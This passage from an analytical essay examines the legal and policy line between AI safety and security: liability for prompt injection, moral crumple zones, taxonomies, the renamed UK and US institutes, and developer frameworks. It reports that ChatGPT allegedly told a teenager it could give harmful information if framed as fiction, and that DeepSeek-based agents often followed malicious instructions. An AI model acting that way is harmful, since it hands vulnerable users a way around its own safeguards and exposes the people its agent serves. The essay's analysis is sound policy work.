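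European law is clearer. As gdpr.blog.hu's *Product liability cybersecurity vulnerability as defectiveness of a product* (2024) explains, the Product Liability Directive's preamble considers a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because a third party helped cause the damage. The product must still be defective, and a successful attack doesn't prove that by itself. Similarly, *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes the AI Act as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and use state-of-the-art measures. The new ban on sexual images goes further by explicitly covering foreseeable ways around the safeguards.

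Developers also can't always rely on the lack of settled practice as a defence. In 1928 two tugs that had no working radios to receive the weather forecast lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Most other tugs had no working radios either, but the court in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. Without an agreed best practice, a developer also can't easily prove that it followed one. But in an American negligence case the injured person has to prove carelessness, so the uncertainty usually helps the developer.

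The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed a test for carelessness that can be adapted to software. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a theft through prompt injection would cost customers $1 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year, and each precaution costs $20,000 a year. A permission check outside the model cuts the chance to 1%, which lowers the expected yearly loss by $40,000, so it would be careless to leave it out. A filter that attackers soon learn to evade cuts the chance only to 4%, which lowers the expected loss by $10,000, so the company could reasonably do without it.

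This suggests that the argument for breaking the chain of causation is weakest for prompt injection in products with too much access. The industry knows about these attacks, and restricting permissions limits the harm even when the model fails. The victim is often a customer who bypassed no safeguards, and the attacker may be a foreign criminal whom nobody can sue. The argument is strongest when a skilled user spends weeks finding a new jailbreak, then deliberately hurts someone else. Making the developer pay for every such crime could discourage it from offering useful models, and the developer wouldn't learn what to improve.

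Responsibility is harder to assign when users harm themselves. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms, which forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. According to the parents, ChatGPT had told him it could give the information if he wanted it for fiction. If that is true, it would be hard to call the bypass unforeseeable. A teenager who rephrases a request is also very different from an expert attacker, although a bug bounty's rules might count what both do as jailbreaking.

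### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the blame for an automated system's failure falls on a human operator who had limited control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As Singhal summarises Elish's idea, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

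In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to counter the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, but she had no control over the software, the decision to switch off the emergency braking or the decision to put only one person in the car.

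A recruiter can end up in a similar position. If an employer asks the recruiter to approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, that leaves 72 seconds for each, without a break. The recruiter's name is on every rejection, so a later inquiry may attribute a mistake to "human error". The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, authority and support, which should make this harder to arrange. But an employer could also use the overseer's appointment as evidence that somebody else was responsible. An investigator should therefore ask whether the recruiter could see enough information to spot a mistake, had time to read it and could reject the system's advice without being penalised.

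Singhal also describes the reverse, in which people blame the machine. When they say that a model "went rogue", they may stop asking who gave it access, wrote its instructions or decided that it was ready to use. Helen Nissenbaum warned about the habit of blaming the computer in 1996. She also described the problem of "many hands", in which many people contribute to a failure and it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. Assigning responsibility is easier if, before anything goes wrong, the company keeps records of who granted each permission and who approved each release.

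## Is the line between safety and security drawn in the right place?

Whether a problem counts as safety or security can determine which public body studies it. It can also determine who gets money to work on it, as with the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems. Specialists disagree about where to draw the line, and some think its position matters little if somebody works on the problems on both sides.

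### The case for dividing by intent

Lin and colleagues want everyone to separate safety from security by whether harm is intended, for practical reasons. They argue that accidents and attacks need different tools, so a company that knows which it faces also knows which specialists to hire. Lawmakers could also write more precise rules, requiring tests before release for safety, and cybersecurity standards and incident response for security.

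But a person can intend to break a system's rules, to harm someone, or both:

| Case | Does the user mean to break the system's rules? | Does the user mean to harm anyone? | Result of dividing by intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient gets wrong advice from a chatbot | No | No | Safety |
| A criminal jailbreaks a chatbot to write malware | Yes | Yes | Security |
| A student tricks a shop's chatbot into swearing, for fun | Yes | No | Security, if breaking the rules is enough |
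| A man has an AI assistant write polite messages to a former partner who has told him to stop | No | Yes | Unclear |

Qi and colleagues place users like the student in a grey area between ordinary use and attack. Lin and colleagues count anyone who pursues "unauthorized objectives" as an adversary, which would include the student. Including the student seems right, because the shop has to fix the same weakness whatever the student's motive, and the next visitor may use it to access another customer's order.

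The man with the polite messages is a bigger problem for this division. By Lin and colleagues' definitions, his case isn't safety, because he intends the harm, and it isn't security, because he doesn't attack any part of the system. Elsewhere they list intentional misuse under security, which goes further than their definition.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, avoids this gap by grouping harmful misuse with attacks. It keeps unintentional failures separate because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. The scheme therefore covers the man's misuse, though defences against intruders still won't stop him.

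### Covering both under one name

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 independent experts write for governments, uses "safety" broadly. According to Lin and colleagues, the 2025 edition's definition included preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". The 2026 edition is also broad, covering malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks, as well as malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses.

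A broad term suits governments because they have to compare these risks. A hospital that loses its records needs them back whether a criminal deleted them or an AI agent did so by mistake. Lin and colleagues trace the broad meaning to early work on AI safety, which was mainly about protecting humanity from future superintelligent systems. They accept that this meaning can be useful in public debate and high-level policy, but object that it now hides differences that engineers need to see.

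A report with a broad title can also leave out some risks. The 2025 edition had sections on bias and privacy, but the 2026 edition has neither. It concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose systems and is meant to complement other work on AI's wider social effects.

Qi and colleagues would let people keep their own definitions, as long as every plan for managing AI risk explicitly covers both safety and security. They worry that people will wrongly assume they share a definition. For example, academics might campaign for "AI safety" rules that they expect to cover attacks, while officials who separate the two fields write rules that leave attacks out. In Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 models, Qi and colleagues found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, and none of those five uses referred to attacks on AI. Word counts are a crude measure,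 since developers can discuss attacks under the heading of safety, but these counts suggest that one field can crowd out the other.

Covering both safety and security may still not be enough. Qi and colleagues note that their framework does not explicitly address privacy and fairness, which have their own research communities. A company could therefore complete a checklist for safety and security without testing its recruitment assistant for bias.

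Hong and colleagues question whether it is useful to label each rule as safety or security. Their rule on refunds above $50 is a safety rule if the worry is an honest mistake and a security rule if the worry is fraud, even though the wording is the same. A more basic problem is that engineers can't check whether an agent follows a safety or security rule if nobody has written it. Of the 80 sets of agent safety and security tests that Hong and colleagues examined, 61% gave no rules for the agent's behaviour, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

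Lin and colleagues could reply that the source of the risk still affects how to enforce and test a rule. The airline assistant's identity check, for example, may catch honest mistakes but miss an attacker. The company can write the rule once but has to test it against both mistakes and attacks.

### Languages with one word for both

The Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian word *bezopasnost* each mean both safety and security. Qi and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describe how this complicated nuclear cooperation. The United States could often share techniques for preventing nuclear accidents, but sharing how it protected against malicious acts might have exposed weaknesses in its own systems. Its negotiators therefore had to specify which kind of help they were offering.

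Talks about AI could run into the same difficulty. If two governments agreed to exchange research on AI *anquan*, one might expect methods for preventing accidents while the other expected details of how developers protect their models from theft. Qi and colleagues also warn that the United States might propose an agreement on "AI safety" that includes security, and surprise countries used to separate talks on the two subjects.

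Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. *Anbao* already refers to guarding and protection, as in arrangements to protect Chinese companies in Peru. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and authors could give both terms in new papers and textbooks.

Zhao returns to the self-driving car whose safety case fails if an attacker can install false software. If the documents use *anquan* for both safety and security, a reviewer may ask for a more complete hazard analysis but never request a threat model or proof that the car rejects false updates. The example is invented, and Zhao doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Zhao acknowledges that Chinese researchers know the concepts differ, but forms, indexes and checklists have no convenient way to record the difference.

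Zhao considers established usage the strongest objection, since the existing terms appear in laws, standards and professional qualifications. To the objection that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term, Zhao replies that "firewall" was once a building term. It is somewhat reassuring that German engineers, whose word *Sicherheit* also covers both meanings, often borrow the English words when they need to be exact.

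### How far should "safety" stretch?

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children, but came to include single incidents and aggression between adults at work. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the meaning of "safety" has widened in the same way.

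Engineers have traditionally been concerned with harm to health, property and the environment. AI safety now also covers new kinds of harm, such as discrimination and human extinction, and milder harm, such as anxiety or low mood from using a chatbot.

Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether the wider meaning of safety is progress. It encourages companies to look for harm that an engineer's traditional checklist would miss, such as an unfair rejection by a hiring tool, and puts pressure on them to state which kinds of harm their safety cases cover. But the field could take on more than it can handle. The journalist Reed Albergotti compares this to making the American agency for workplace safety responsible for discrimination and for retraining laid-off workers. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include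 "pretty much all values under the sun".

Albergotti's comparison is persuasive about dividing the work, but it depends on another agency doing the rest. American workers can take a discrimination complaint to the EEOC. Narrowing the meaning of AI safety does little damage only if a similar agency handles bias in AI systems.

### The renamed institutes

On February 14, 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its scope. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

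In the same announcement, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But Fearnley and Habli quote an earlier government description that included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. So the official scope did change, though the researchers' daily work may not have.

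Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other government programmes would deal with bias, including one that funds technical and social remedies for discrimination. He also wrote that the institute couldn't ignore risks from the models themselves, as opposed to people misusing them. Addressing those risks is safety work by Lin and colleagues' definitions, so the institute's new name doesn't match their division by intent.

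The change disappointed the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. Its associate director saw a move away from safety and towards national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, warned in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* against separating bias too rigidly from other problems. He also doubted the change would make much practical difference, because he thought earlier efforts had been largely ineffective.

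The institute's later work has been broader than its new name suggests. In December 2025 it published a survey in which a third of British participants said they had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year. Its researchers also helped run experiments with nearly 77,000 people on how chatbots change political opinions. Both projects studied effects that can occur without an attacker, though neither was about unequal treatment of groups. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the new name as a sign of a broader mandate covering both safety and security, although the British government had presented it as a sharper focus.

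On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" without adding "security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that censorship and regulation would no longer hold innovators back. The centre would study "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, examine foreign AI systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

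The American centre kept working on bias, but the word took on a different meaning. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners had dropped "AI fairness" and added reducing "ideological bias". That September the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, and that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions. The evaluation covered political bias and prompt injection, but not whether a model treats job applicants or borrowers equally.

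### Do developers' frameworks show that AI is safe?

Companies, as well as governments, decide what counts as AI safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, a developer typically lists dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them, and promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a threshold.

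Singhal argues that these frameworks deliver security rather than safety, for three reasons. First, safety depends on what risk society will tolerate, but the developers set the thresholds themselves. Meta, for example, commits to going ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. Second, safety is a property of the whole system, including its users and the tools connected to it, but the frameworks mainly address the model. Third, safety work can stop once the remaining risk is tolerable, but defence against adaptable attackers has no such stopping point, so its owner has to choose when it is good enough. A developer could follow its framework perfectly and still release a system whose risks most people would reject.

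Khlaaf and Myers West make a related criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper from the AI Now Institute. They accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means using established safety engineering terms but changing their meaning. In older industries, a safety case shows that a system meets a risk limit that society has already accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to help set the limit.

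Suppose a chemical plant expects a dangerous rise in pressure once a year, and society will tolerate one resulting explosion every 2,000 years. The emergency valve can then fail at most once in 2,000 uses, or 0.05% of the time. Engineers would place it in the third of four standard levels, which allows a failure rate between 0.01% and 0.1%. Society sets the tolerable risk first, and engineers then have to show that the valve meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West take this division of labour from Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and society should decide which are acceptable.

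Defenders of the frameworks can argue, as Singhal acknowledges, that the frameworks already consider how people will use a model and what harm may remain. They can also point out that independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Singhal replies that the developer still chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards.

The defender can add that no public body has set a tolerable level of risk for most of these dangers, so abandoning the companies' thresholds could leave no thresholds. The method for the valve also doesn't transfer easily, because engineers can estimate how often pressure will rise, but nobody can reliably estimate how often people will try to build a weapon with a model's help, or how often they will succeed.

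Singhal's definition of security is also open to challenge. A lift manufacturer sets a weight limit and fits a sensor that stops the lift when it is overloaded. The sensor enforces the manufacturer's limit, but most people would call it a safety device because it prevents accidents. The frameworks' safeguards may likewise count as safety when they reduce harm. Singhal accepts that they can reduce real risk and leaves open how effective they are.

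The objection about who decides doesn't depend on that definition. A lift manufacturer usually has to meet public standards as well as its own, and an outside inspector can check the sensor. AI developers could keep running the tests and supplying the evidence while a public body decided how much risk to accept. Singhal also wants incident reports to record who made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did.
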